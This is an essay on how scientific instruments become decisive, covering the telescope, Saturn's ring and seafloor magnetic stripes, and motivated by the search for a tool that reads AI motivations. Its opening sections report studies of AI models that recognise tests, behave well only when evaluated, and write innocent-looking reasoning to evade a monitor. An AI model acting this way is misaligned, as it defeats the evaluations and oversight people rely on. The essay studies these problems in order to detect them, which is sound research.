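# Decisive scientific instruments and the search for one that reads AI motivations

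## What an instrument's reading can settle

A scientific instrument is a device or procedure that turns some state of the thing under study into a reading people can inspect. Most instruments do routine work, but a few have ended disputes. The telescope, the magnetometers that ships tow above the seafloor, and the laser interferometers that detect gravitational waves all gave readings that people on the losing side of an argument came to accept. AI safety researchers still disagree about what AI models are trying to do, and some want an instrument that would read a model's motivations directly.

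### Why passing the tests is not enough

Developers mostly judge a model by setting it tasks, recording what it does and looking for harm. Suppose two models behave alike in every test, but one would act the same way with real users, while the other behaves well only because somebody is testing it. Their test records match, so studying the records more closely will not distinguish them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this into a theorem. If θ is a hypothesis about how a model would behave across all situations, and P(θ) is the distribution of test records it predicts, then a test can verify θ only if no rival hypothesis predicts exactly the same distribution. But if a model's behaviour can depend on a cue that correlates with being tested, even an imperfect one, it is easy to construct a rival that matches θ on the test and departs from it elsewhere.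 As a small example, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, an openly available model, to comply when the prompt announced an evaluation and to diverge when it did not. Tests still catch bad behaviour that shows up in them, and Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that they remain informative, but a pass proves less than people tend to assume.

Real models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so random guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

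Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, declined to give a formal safety assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. According to the model's February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions, but asked that its results not count for or against the model. The UK AI Security Institute ran different tests and found that such remarks are a poor guide to how often a model recognises a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, against 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models about single interactions, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%.

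Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is much less clear. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing suspicion of a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation (a task that looks staged may also look more obviously dangerous), and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test, guessed that it was probably expected to pour anyway, and poured. *A Calibrated Instrument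 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites further work by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's statements that it was in a test had little effect on what it did.

A small average effect would not settle much, because the worry is about the particular model that does hide something, and about the reasons behind good behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* considers models that cheat on their training tasks. One might cheat because it wants the reward, another out of a set of habits that happened to be rewarded, and a third because doing well in training leads to deployment and later to power. All three behave the same way in training but might behave very differently afterwards. Predicting the difference would require knowing their motivations, meaning roughly whatever inside a system makes it favour some outcomes over others.

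Prediction matters here because the most important test cannot be run safely. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, observes that checking whether an advanced AI would turn down a real chance to seize control means offering it that chance. People can sometimes predict behavior without testing it. Carlsmith is quite confident that a best friend, Bob, would not commit murder given the opportunity, although Bob has never had one. People know enough about Bob to extrapolate, but they mostly lack that kind of knowledge about AI models.

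### Reading a model from outside and from inside

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that produces text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. As the network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, from which it produces the output.

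Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is still text the model produces, and it can leave out parts of the model's thinking. Training can also make it misleading. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving. The model kept misbehaving but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. Developers can do something similar by mistake. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning.

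A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's activations or weights. The usual argument for white-box tools is that a deceptive model can say whatever its testers hope to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* presents this argument and then disputes it, objecting that people who find it convincing hold behavioural tests to a standard that white-box tools do not meet either, since even the best of them have built-in errors.

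Kaplan further trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, and ran both kinds of tool on the resulting models. The white-box readings moved steadily as the harmful share rose. With three-quarters of the advice harmful, the model's answers still looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, and they visibly changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the written reasoning and asked again, the answers also shifted as the harmful share rose. The white-box readings had therefore picked up a change that the ordinary behavioural test missed, but this finding was persuasive because a second behavioural test agreed with them.

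### What a positive reading is worth

People learn how far to trust an instrument by testing it on known cases, which are targets whose true state is known by other means. Kaplan uses the example of a laboratory scale. Its users weigh the same object twice to see whether the readings agree, put a 100-gram weight on it to see whether it reads 100 grams, and state the smallest difference it can resolve. Calibration means using such tests to establish how readings relate to true states.

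Calibration also helps expose artifacts, which are readings that come from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis rather than the target. Li and colleagues found one in their own field. How test-like a transcript of real use appeared to a model depended partly on which other model had written it. The transcript's source accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none, and could change which model ranked as most test-aware.

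For an instrument that gives yes-or-no readings, two numbers describe performance on known cases. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target state that the instrument flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of cases without that state that it flags anyway. Neither number is the one people usually want, which is how likely a flagged case is to be a real one. Getting there takes Bayes' theorem, and the simplest version uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a rule that comes to this for a positive reading:

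**odds after a positive reading = prior odds × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)**

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is bad, meaning that it behaves well only under test, and that an instrument has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The prior odds that a model is bad are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. Equivalently, among 100,000 models, the instrument flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so about eleven in twelve of the 1,089 flagged models are good.

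This is a good instrument by most standards. One flag makes the odds that a model is bad 90 times higher. But bad models are so rare that the accusation is still probably false.

Two people who see the same flag can agree completely about the instrument and still disagree about the model. A sceptic who started at 1 in 1,000 ends at 8%, while a worried colleague who started at 1 in 10 ends at 91%.

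An instrument is decisive in a dispute when the side its readings count against accepts them too. For two people who reason by the formula, this requires agreement on the error rates and a ratio large enough to outweigh the difference between their starting probabilities. Moving the sceptic from 1 in 1,000 to 99% would take a ratio of about 99,000. With sensitivity still at 90%, the instrument could give no more than about one false positive per 110,000 good models. Showing that the error rate is that low, at the usual 95% confidence, would require testing some 330,000 models already known by other means to be good, without a single false alarm.

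An easier option is to combine instruments. A positive reading from a second instrument with the same error rates would raise the sceptic's estimate from 8% to about 89%, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Running the first instrument again might add nothing, since the same artifact could cause a false reading both times. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* gives white-box tools roughly this role, as one signal among several, with errors that differ from those of behavioural tests.

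The formula leaves out whether people can follow the evidence. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that a suspicious white-box reading alone will not persuade decision-makers to do anything expensive, such as withdrawing a model. The essay argues that the evidence must eventually include behaviour that many people can understand, although white-box tools might help find or explain it. This is a forecast about audiences, and an instrument with a long enough record might prove it wrong, but Kaplan's experiment fits it well so far.

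### What to ask of an instrument

The same questions apply to a telescope and to a tool that reads activations. Which known cases did people test it on, how did they measure its errors, and do those cases resemble the disputed one?

Known cases for checking an instrument are harder to find for a model's hidden state than for a scale. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wanted to know whether white-box tools can detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. They had no known cases to check the tools against. Asking the model in a separate conversation does not reveal what it recognised in the original one, and the origin of a prompt does not show it either, because a model may take a test item for an ordinary request. So they created known cases by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer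 whenever it recognised a test, and to keep the subject out of its written reasoning. They then tried three families of white-box tools on activations from before the sign appeared, and none could reliably predict it.

Measuring errors takes care even when the cases are available. Kaplan imagines a study in which a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. The rise may not reflect a change in the model, because models answer differently each time and the AI judges that score them make mistakes. The figures mean little until someone has compared two runs of an unchanged model. A report of "no change" also needs to state how large a change the test could have missed.

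Resemblance is the hardest of these to secure. With a prompt that made the habit more prominent, the model that Donnelly and colleagues built used its sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. That is less often than on real conversations with users (14.8%). The known cases are therefore largely ones in which a model recognised exam questions. A tool that passed on those would still be unproven on safety tests, where hidden recognition matters most. Relevant cases also become scarcer as models improve. Carlsmith notes that a more capable AI has dangerous options in more situations, leaving fewer in which anyone can safely test it.

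## The telescope and its trials on known objects, 1609–1660

Early telescope users could check the instrument against many known objects, but only on Earth. Anyone who doubted what it showed across a valley could walk over and look. Alfonso Fontanelli, a diplomat from Modena, attended the first trial in Florence and wrote that the group had made out a very small roe deer three miles away.

In March 1610 Galileo Galilei, a professor of mathematics at Padua, announced that he had seen mountains on the Moon and four moons circling Jupiter. His readers could check what a telescope showed on Earth by walking up to the object. They could not do this with Jupiter, so they had to decide whether an instrument that was reliable for objects on Earth was also reliable for planets.

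### Galileo's telescope on Earth and in the sky

The telescope was a tube with a convex lens at the far end and a concave one next to the eye. Galileo built his first after hearing reports of a Dutch invention. His first telescope made things look three times nearer, and within months he had one that made them look more than thirty times nearer. In *The Sidereal Messenger* (1610), the short book that announced his discoveries, he warned that a telescope magnifying less than 20 times would not show readers what he had seen.

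Galileo also explained how to check a telescope's magnification. The observer cuts out two paper circles, one 20 times as wide as the other, and fixes both to the same wall. Standing well back, the observer looks at the small circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large one with the other eye unaided. If they appear the same size, the telescope magnifies 20 times. This is a proper calibration and requires no theory of lenses, but it tests only magnification. A telescope that magnifies exactly 20 times could still show things that are not there.

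Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna on the nights of 24 and 25 April 1610. Martin Horky, a Bohemian assistant to Giovanni Magini, the professor of mathematics there, then wrote about it to Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague. Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?* recounts that, according to Horky's letter, the instrument worked wonderfully on earthly objects but badly in the sky, where fixed stars appeared double. Both Horky and Magini took the moons of Jupiter for an optical illusion, according to *Martin Horky*, a short biography from IMSS, Florence's museum of the history of science.

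Horky secretly took a cast of Galileo's lens and published a hostile pamphlet, but his question was fair. When a star that looks single to the naked eye looks double through a telescope, the telescope has failed on something close to a known case. The trials on earth were also a poor guide to the sky, because a paper circle in daylight is large and evenly lit, while a star is a bright point on black. Early telescopes had a narrow field of view and produced blurring and coloured fringes, especially towards the edge. Hasdale, a correspondent of Galileo's in Prague, reported in April 1610 that Magini had once seen three suns while watching a solar eclipse through coloured glasses he had made himself. Glass could presumably create the appearance of four moons around Jupiter too.

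Horky did see Jupiter's moons. His pamphlet reports two small spots near the planet on the first night and four on the second, and Biagioli found the same arrangements in Galileo's log for those nights. Horky recorded the spots correctly but disputed what they meant, and two nights of observation could not show him that he was wrong.

Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons by tracking their positions over many nights. On 7 January 1610 he saw three little stars in a line with Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west, and took them for ordinary fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west. On the 10th he saw only two, both to the east. By the 11th he had concluded that they were circling the planet, and on the 13th he found a fourth. His book records more than sixty such arrangements over 44 almost consecutive nights.

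In 1611 the Roman mathematician Luca Valerio argued that Jupiter's moons were not an illusion produced by the telescope. If they were, the same glass aimed the same way at the planet should produce the same false image every time, rather than three spots to the west one evening and a different arrangement on another. Galileo made a similar point by offering 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and not around the others.

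Valerio's argument does not rule out every artifact. A flaw that depends on how someone holds the tube, or where they place their eye, would also produce moving spots. But it would be strange for such a flaw to keep four spots close to a line and move them back and forth on a regular schedule, and even stranger for it to do so in telescopes made by other people.

### Confirmation without Galileo's help

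Independent confirmation of Jupiter's moons required a telescope that Galileo had not made. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, was the first to provide it, in May 1610, using a telescope he had built himself. Kepler had endorsed Galileo in print that spring without having a telescope good enough to check. He finally saw the moons between 30 August and 9 September, through a telescope that Galileo had made for the Elector of Cologne. His sighting was weaker confirmation than Santini's because a fault in Galileo's lens-making could have misled both Galileo and Kepler.

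In a letter to Kepler, translated in Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*, Galileo complained that many people in five Italian cities had seen Jupiter's moons but remained "silent on the subject and undecided".

The opinion of the Jesuit mathematicians under Christoph Clavius at the Collegio Romano in Rome carried the most weight in Catholic Europe. Ledvoňová (2016), in *Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já* ("I Am Now the Starry Messenger"), follows their change of mind. Their first telescope, built by their colleague Paolo Lembo, did not show Jupiter's moons. That autumn Galileo heard second-hand that Clavius had joked that somebody would first have to build a telescope that made the four stars, and then it could show them. Galileo wrote to Clavius that the tube needed a firm mount, because even the observer's pulse and breathing would spoil the view.

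By late November the Jesuits had two good telescopes, one from Lembo and one from Santini. They saw the spots near Jupiter on several nights but still would not say that the spots were planets. About two more weeks of daily records convinced them, and on 17 December Clavius wrote to Galileo to confirm the discovery. Mark Welser, a German correspondent of Galileo's who had refused to believe in the moons, accepted them largely because Clavius had.

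In April 1611 Cardinal Bellarmine asked the Jesuits whether the discoveries were real. Five days later they confirmed the moons of Jupiter without hesitation, but they were more careful about the Milky Way, and they had seen Saturn only as an oblong, not as the three bodies Galileo described. They all saw uneven patches of light and dark on the Moon but disagreed about the cause. The younger men accepted that these were mountains and valleys, while Clavius thought it more likely that the Moon was smooth and that some parts were denser than others and so looked different in sunlight. He no longer doubted the telescope, but he objected to inferring a landscape from a pattern of light, and greater magnification alone would not have forced him to accept that inference.

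Scholars disagree about how hard it was to confirm Galileo's observations. According to Biagioli's summary, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend regarded Galileo's evidence as deeply problematic and thought it could persuade people only with the help of ad hoc hypotheses and propaganda. This view had some basis, because nobody at the time, including Galileo, could fully explain how a telescope worked, and so nobody could derive from optics that it would behave in the sky as it did on Earth. The historian Albert Van Helden has stressed the practical obstacles, because observers needed a suitable telescope, a great deal of labour, good eyesight and something like a gift for observing.

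Biagioli thinks that replication was fairly easy, that Galileo knew it, and that he worried less about disbelief than about rivals who would confirm his discoveries and then make the next ones. Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, but not to Kepler, who had begged for one. His book leaves out how he ground his lenses, their focal lengths, and the ring of card or metal that covered the poor outer part of the front lens. In May 1610 he told the Grand Duke of Tuscany's secretary that he did not want to have to show anyone but a servant of the Grand Duke how he made telescopes.

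Biagioli seems to have the stronger argument about the moons of Jupiter. Acceptance took about nine months, during two of which Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe, and a merchant working without instructions confirmed the moons in two months. The lack of a theory of how the telescope worked did not delay acceptance much either, because people who could not explain a telescope could still build a second one and check whether the two agreed. This was easy partly because a moderately good telescope was enough to show the moons, whereas nobody yet had one good enough for Saturn.

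### What the phases of Venus could decide

Late in 1610, after his book came out but before the Jesuits' report, Galileo watched Venus change from a small round disc to a larger half-disc and then to a crescent. This discovery bore more directly on the layout of the heavens. The Jesuits had noticed changes in Venus's brightness and size that November, but at first attributed them to a defect in the telescope.

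In Ptolemy's system, which astronomers had taught for centuries, Venus and the Sun both circle the Earth, and Venus is always closer to the Earth than the Sun is. Its sunlit half would then face mostly away from the Earth, so nobody would ever see it full. If Venus goes through every phase, it must pass behind the Sun as well as in front of it, which rules out Ptolemy's arrangement.

Galileo concluded from the phases of Venus that all the planets turn around the Sun, but the phases do not establish this on their own. In the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Because Venus still circles the Sun, Tycho's system predicts the same phases as that of Copernicus, in which the Earth moves. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is therefore 1, and seeing the phases does not change the odds between the two systems, however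 sharp the telescope. The Jesuits adopted Tycho's system in 1620.

### Saturn and the quarrel over telescopes

Saturn puzzled astronomers for half a century, and their argument became as much about telescopes as about the planet. *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675* (Van Helden, 1970) describes the dispute in detail. In July 1610, Galileo first looked at Saturn and saw three bodies, a large one in the middle and a smaller one almost touching it on each side. He warned that a weaker telescope would blur them into an olive shape. This is roughly what the Jesuits saw, and in May 1612 he blamed such reports on imperfect instruments or imperfect eyes. He wrote that he had looked a thousand times (Van Helden doubts the number) and that the planet had never changed.

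Later that year Saturn's two companions disappeared. Galileo asked in print whether what he had seen through the telescope had been an illusion. The companions reappeared in later years, sometimes looking more like handles than balls.

Galileo's rule was to trust the telescope that separated more detail. The rule was sensible and had worked on Jupiter, but it failed on Saturn, because the gaps he saw between its three apparent bodies were an artifact. They appeared in a fairly good telescope but not in a worse or better one.

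Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician, explained Saturn's changing appearance in *Systema Saturnium* (1659). A flat ring surrounds Saturn without touching it, tilted relative to the plane in which the planets move. As Saturn travels around the Sun, people on Earth see the ring from different angles. When the ring is tilted well toward or away from Earth, it looks like a pair of handles, and when it is edge-on, it disappears. Van Helden points out that the ring was invisible when Huygens worked out the theory, so he had not simply seen the answer.

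Huygens had to explain why so many competent people had seen separate globes instead of a ring, and he blamed their telescopes. He had discovered a moon of Saturn in 1655, and he argued that a telescope good enough to reveal it deserved preference when observers disagreed about the planet's shape. The argument has some force, since the moon is real and picking it out takes a decent telescope. But observers in England and Danzig had already seen it and taken it for a fixed star, so Huygens's success owed something to his attention as well as his telescope. Picking out a faint point of light is also a different task from tracing the thin arm of a ring beside a bright disc.

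Prince Leopold de' Medici, to whom Huygens had dedicated the book, asked him how far away a person with good eyesight could read a certain printed character through his telescopes. The prince also requested an exact copy of the character and a specimen of Huygens's unit of length, so that he could run the same test in Florence on telescopes by other makers. Huygens obliged, but objected that telescopes should be compared at night, because by day a kind of mist seems to cover whatever one looks at. Horky had raised much the same difficulty fifty years earlier. A daylight test on print may therefore rank telescopes differently from a test on planets.

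In July 1660 a reply to Huygens appeared under the name of Eustachio Divini, an internationally known telescope maker in Rome. Honoré Fabri, a French Jesuit, had written it up in Latin and added his own theory. Divini's longest telescope was 27 feet long, compared with 23 feet for Huygens's, and its front lens had a wider opening. Divini reported that between 1653 and 1658 he had seen Saturn's companions round and completely separate from the planet, once in front of respected witnesses. The gaps between the globe and the handles looked darker to him than the surrounding sky, so he argued that they could not be holes. He had never managed to see a dark band that Huygens reported across the planet, and suggested that Huygens had either invented it or been misled by a flaw in his lenses. He also said that he and Fabri had been watching Saturn's moon since 1657, and that earlier observers had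 missed it through inattention.

Fabri proposed that Saturn had four more satellites, two bright and two dark, which moved behind the planet and combined to produce its various shapes. He was also defending a stationary Earth against Huygens, who was a Copernican.

Comparing the telescopes directly did not help. In Rome, a traveller named Guisony compared one of Divini's telescopes with an English one and thought the English one better, but Divini, who was there, preferred his own. Each side judged telescopes by whether they showed the Saturn it believed in. Divini reasoned, as Galileo had, that his telescope must be superior because it separated Saturn's globes. Van Helden found enough evidence to cast serious doubt on the usual assumption that Divini's telescopes were inferior to Huygens's.

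### The model at the end of the gallery

Leopold gave the question to the Accademia del Cimento, his circle of experimenters in Florence. Giovanni Alfonso Borelli wrote the main report, although Divini had named him as a witness to the separate globes. Borelli noted that they could not directly check the three-bodied shape for another eight or nine years, when the ring would again be nearly edge-on. So in the summer of 1660 the academicians built a model of Saturn.

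They built a globe with a ring in the proportions Huygens had given, set it up at the end of a gallery, and lit it with four torches hidden from the observer. They viewed it from 128 braccia away (about 75 metres according to IMSS's *Saturn's system*, slightly less according to Van Helden) through two telescopes, one excellent and one shorter and worse. With the ring tilted almost edge-on, the good telescope showed an unbroken streak of light on either side of the globe, while the poor one showed two separate little balls.

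IMSS explains that at that angle the parts of the ring nearest the planet look very thin, so a weak telescope misses them but still picks up the outer ends. Borelli added that small bright things look round from far away. The resulting image matched the triple Saturn of 1610, but this time everyone could walk down the gallery and confirm that the object had a ring.

The academicians knew the shape of the model, which was also a weakness of the trial. They realised that this knowledge helped them trace the fine connections between the globe and the apparent balls. They therefore brought in people who had not seen the model up close, including, Borelli says, some very ignorant ones, and had each of them separately draw what they saw. These observers stood only 37 braccia away, a little over 20 metres, and apparently used the naked eye. In an earlier daylight trial at this distance, observers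 had seen separate globes with the naked eye and the ring with a small telescope.

Almost all of the uninformed observers drew a disc between two detached balls. One man with exceptional eyesight drew a band around the globe, and a few drew strange designs that resembled nothing in the gallery. Borelli gives no count, so no error rate can be calculated. The drawings also seem to have tested eyesight and not the two telescopes, which only people who knew about the ring had compared. Still, the central result does not depend much on bias, because observers who knew about the ring would be inclined to see it, yet they saw balls through the poor telescope.

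The academicians tested Fabri's theory the same way. They built a model with two light and two dark satellites, lit it with four torches, and viewed it through telescopes of various sizes and quality. However they arranged the satellites, they could reproduce Saturn's three-bodied and solitary appearances but never its handles. In Huygens's model, the edge of the ring kept catching the light when it should have disappeared, so they had to make the ring very thin and completely smooth. Huygens had supposed a thicker ring whose edge reflected no light, so the trial counted against that part of his theory.

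The model in the gallery showed that a ring would look like three bodies through a poor enough telescope, so Divini's honest observations were no longer evidence against Huygens. But it could not show that Saturn has a ring, and for that the academicians had to go back to observations of the planet itself. Borelli went through drawings that the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi had made without any theory of Saturn to defend. In most of them the distance between the companions was the same, about nine parts to the planet's four. Huygens's theory required a constant length, and Fabri's did not allow it. In July and August most of the academicians also saw a short streak of shadow on the ring, just where Huygens's geometry predicted the planet would cast one. Huygens had never noticed it himself. Leopold wrote to tell him about it but did not mention that they had seen it through a telescope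 made by Divini.

Even then the academy did not announce a winner, and it asked Huygens not to make its reports public. Leopold clearly thought the ring was the better theory, but he told Huygens that some of his own observations still seemed to disagree with it. Fabri had privately admitted to a go-between that he was defending his satellites only as one hypothesis among many. The important astronomers in Europe did not all accept the ring until about 1670, after several adjustments to the theory.

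## The marine magnetometer and the dated stripes of the seafloor

The marine magnetometer gained acceptance more easily than the telescope, because the scientists who argued over what its readings meant mostly agreed that the readings were accurate. In 1955 a survey ship began towing one off the west coast of the United States and found a pattern of magnetic stripes in the seafloor. For about a decade, scientists could not use the map of these stripes to settle their arguments, because nobody knew how old the stripes were.

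They eventually helped to settle a dispute about whether continents move. Alfred Wegener had proposed in 1912 that they do, but most geologists could not see how a continent could push through solid rock. Lawrence Morley recalls in *The Zebra Pattern* that when he was studying geophysics in Toronto around 1950, people who thought drift possible were "the lunatic fringe". In the early 1960s the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz offered a way round the problem by suggesting that new seafloor forms along the mid-ocean ridges, which are long underwater mountain chains, and spreads away on both sides. In *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, Vine (1966) compares this to a conveyor belt that carries the continents at a few centimetres a year.

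### How a towed magnetometer works

The first towed magnetometers were fluxgates, which the oil company Gulf had developed and the US Navy had adopted for finding submarines. In a fluxgate, a coil magnetises a small iron core one way and then the other, as strongly as the core allows. The Earth's field makes this cycle slightly lopsided, and a second coil picks up the lopsidedness as a voltage. Fluxgates are sensitive, but their zero point drifts, as Auster (2008) explains in *How to measure earth’s magnetic field*, so users have to keep correcting it against another reference.

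A proton-precession magnetometer avoids this problem. Its sensor is a bottle of water, alcohol or another liquid rich in hydrogen, with a coil around it. A strong current in the coil lines up the hydrogen nuclei, which are single protons and behave like tiny spinning magnets. When the current stops, the protons wobble around the direction of the Earth's field, as a tilted top wobbles around the vertical, and induce a faint signal in the coil. The frequency of the signal gives the strength of the field:

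**f = (γ ÷ 2π) × B**

Here f is the frequency, B is the field strength, and γ is the gyromagnetic ratio, which links the proton's magnetism to its spin. Dividing γ by 2π gives about 0.0426 hertz per nanotesla. In a field of 50,000 nanotesla, which is typical of middle latitudes, the frequency is 2,128.819 hertz, according to INTERMAGNET's *Instrumentation/Specifications*, a manual for magnetic observatories. An extra 400 nanotesla raises the frequency by about 17 hertz.

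The calibration depends on a physical constant, γ, which is the same for every proton, so two teams using different bottles, coils and electronics should get the same frequency in the same field. A poor instrument may lose the signal in noise, but its conversion from hertz to nanotesla is the same as any other's. The signal fades within a second or so, and its frequency gives the strength of the field, which was enough for a survey, but not its direction.

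### Stripes without an explanation

Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography arranged for the *Pioneer*, a US Coast and Geodetic Survey ship, to tow a fluxgate magnetometer while it charted the seafloor. The data come from eleven cruises of the *Pioneer* and one of a navy ship in 1955 and 1956, according to *Marine magnetic data from twelve cruises of Pioneer and Rehoboth* (Scheirer, Fernandez and colleagues, 2023), which republished them.

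Mason and Raff (1961), in *Magnetic Survey off the West Coast of North America*, describe towing the sensor 500 feet behind the ship to escape the ship's own magnetism. About once a month they took it ashore and compared it with a proton-precession magnetometer, which also tied the fluxgate's readings to the proton constant. They put the typical error of a single reading at 15 nanotesla, and the field usually varied by about 30 nanotesla over a day. The anomalies that remained after they subtracted the smooth regional field were about 400 nanotesla. Neither drift nor daily variation could plausibly have produced them.

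The map showed bands of stronger and weaker magnetic field running almost exactly north to south for about 900 kilometres, across seafloor that was nearly featureless in places. Geologists had seen nothing on this scale on land. The bands showed up clearly only because the ship happened to sail mostly east and west, across them, according to a caption to NOAA's *Early magnetic profiles from PIONEER surveys*.

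Mason and Raff considered three kinds of structure that might lie under the stripes: lava flows in an upper layer of the crust, raised blocks of the main crust, and magnetic rock that had pushed up from below. They adjusted the shape of each by trial and error until the field it would produce matched a measured profile, and all three matched almost exactly. They therefore couldn't tell from the readings which structure was there, just as astronomers couldn't use Venus to decide between the systems of Tycho and Copernicus. A more precise magnetometer presumably wouldn't have helped, because they could have adjusted all three structures to fit the sharper profile too.

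The map's one immediate use was to measure offsets along faults. Where a fault cut across the stripes, geophysicists could slide one side of the map along the fault until the pattern matched. Vacquier (1961) extended the survey westward and found an offset of about 1,185 kilometres at the Mendocino fault. How far the rock had actually slid also turned out to depend on what the stripes were, though it seemed natural at the time to conclude that it had slid the full distance.

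### The hypothesis of Vine, Matthews and Morley

Fred Vine, a research student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews used data from a different ocean. In November 1962 HMS *Owen* had surveyed a small part of the Carlsberg Ridge in the Indian Ocean. Vine and Matthews chose two isolated hills that looked like volcanoes and used a computer to calculate what magnetisation would explain the field above each. In the results, one hill was magnetised roughly along the present field and the other roughly against it, though the fit was good only for the second.

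Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, proposed an explanation that also covered the Pacific stripes:

1. Hot rock rises at a ridge and solidifies into new crust.
2. As the rock cools below a certain temperature, called its Curie temperature, it becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field at that moment and keeps this magnetisation afterwards.
3. The new crust moves away from the ridge on both sides, and more forms in the gap.
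4. Every so often the Earth's field reverses, so that north and south magnetic poles change places. Crust that forms after a reversal has the opposite magnetisation to the crust on either side of it.

At most latitudes, rock with normal magnetisation strengthens the present field above it and reversed rock weakens it. Where the two alternate in stripes parallel to the ridge, a ship crossing them would record alternating highs and lows. Vine and Matthews conceded that strongly and weakly magnetised rocks could also produce such contrasts, even if all were magnetised in the same direction. They thought reversals more plausible because reversals did not require the crust to alternate between different kinds of rock.

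Morley, by then at the Geological Survey of Canada, had reached the same idea in December 1962, when he read Dietz's paper on seafloor spreading. He could not get the idea published. Morley (1986) recounts in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* that *Nature* turned it down for lack of room, and that the *Journal of Geophysical Research* kept it all summer before a referee wrote that it would be better discussed "at a cocktail party" than published in a serious journal. Vine and Matthews's article appeared in *Nature* in September 1963.

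The referee was rude but had reason to doubt the hypothesis. It combined seafloor spreading, which most geologists doubted, with reversals of the Earth's field, which some specialists in rock magnetism doubted. It also gave no way to check either, because a stripe 20 kilometres wide might represent half a million years of spreading or ten million. Vine himself wrote in 1966 that the idea had begun with very little concrete evidence and had in some ways raised more problems than it solved.

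### A calendar of reversals from lava on land

Geologists had known for decades that some rocks have reversed magnetisation. At a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in 1953, Keith Runcorn, a British geophysicist, took this to mean that the Earth's field had reversed. James Balsley and Arthur Buddington objected that a rock could reverse itself without any change in the Earth's field. If it contains two magnetic minerals, one becomes magnetised first as the rock cools, and its field can magnetise the second in the opposite direction. If the second ends up stronger, the whole rock appears reversed. A three-day conference in 1954 did not settle the question.

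Comparing rocks of the same age from different places could show whether reversed magnetisation came from the rock's own minerals (self-reversal) or from the Earth's field. If the minerals were responsible, lavas from the same period should show a mixture of normal and reversed magnetisation, whereas a reversal of the field should have left them all with the same polarity.

This required accurate ages, which geologists got from potassium–argon dating. Lava contains a little potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium that decays at a known rate, partly into argon gas. Argon mostly escapes from molten lava but stays trapped once the lava is solid. The ratio of trapped argon to remaining potassium shows how long ago the lava solidified. Young lava is difficult to date this way, because only about one potassium-40 atom in 1,800 decays in a million years, and most of those become calcium rather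 than argon.

Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple in California, and their rivals Ian McDougall and Don Tarling in Australia, began combining these ages with magnetic measurements in 1963. Over the next few years, their results showed that lavas of the same age have the same polarity wherever they come from, at least for the last few million years (*Geomagnetic Excursions*, 2019). This made self-reversal unlikely as the general explanation. It also produced a timeline of reversals that was independent of ship surveys and of any theory about the seafloor.

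In 1965 Vine and Tuzo Wilson, who had been Morley's supervisor, compared the early, incomplete calendar with the stripes at the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off Vancouver Island. The version they used put the latest reversal at 1 million years ago and lacked a short period of normal field just before it. They therefore matched a pair of narrow stripes to the wrong period, which made the spreading look very erratic, with an average rate of 1.5 centimetres a year.

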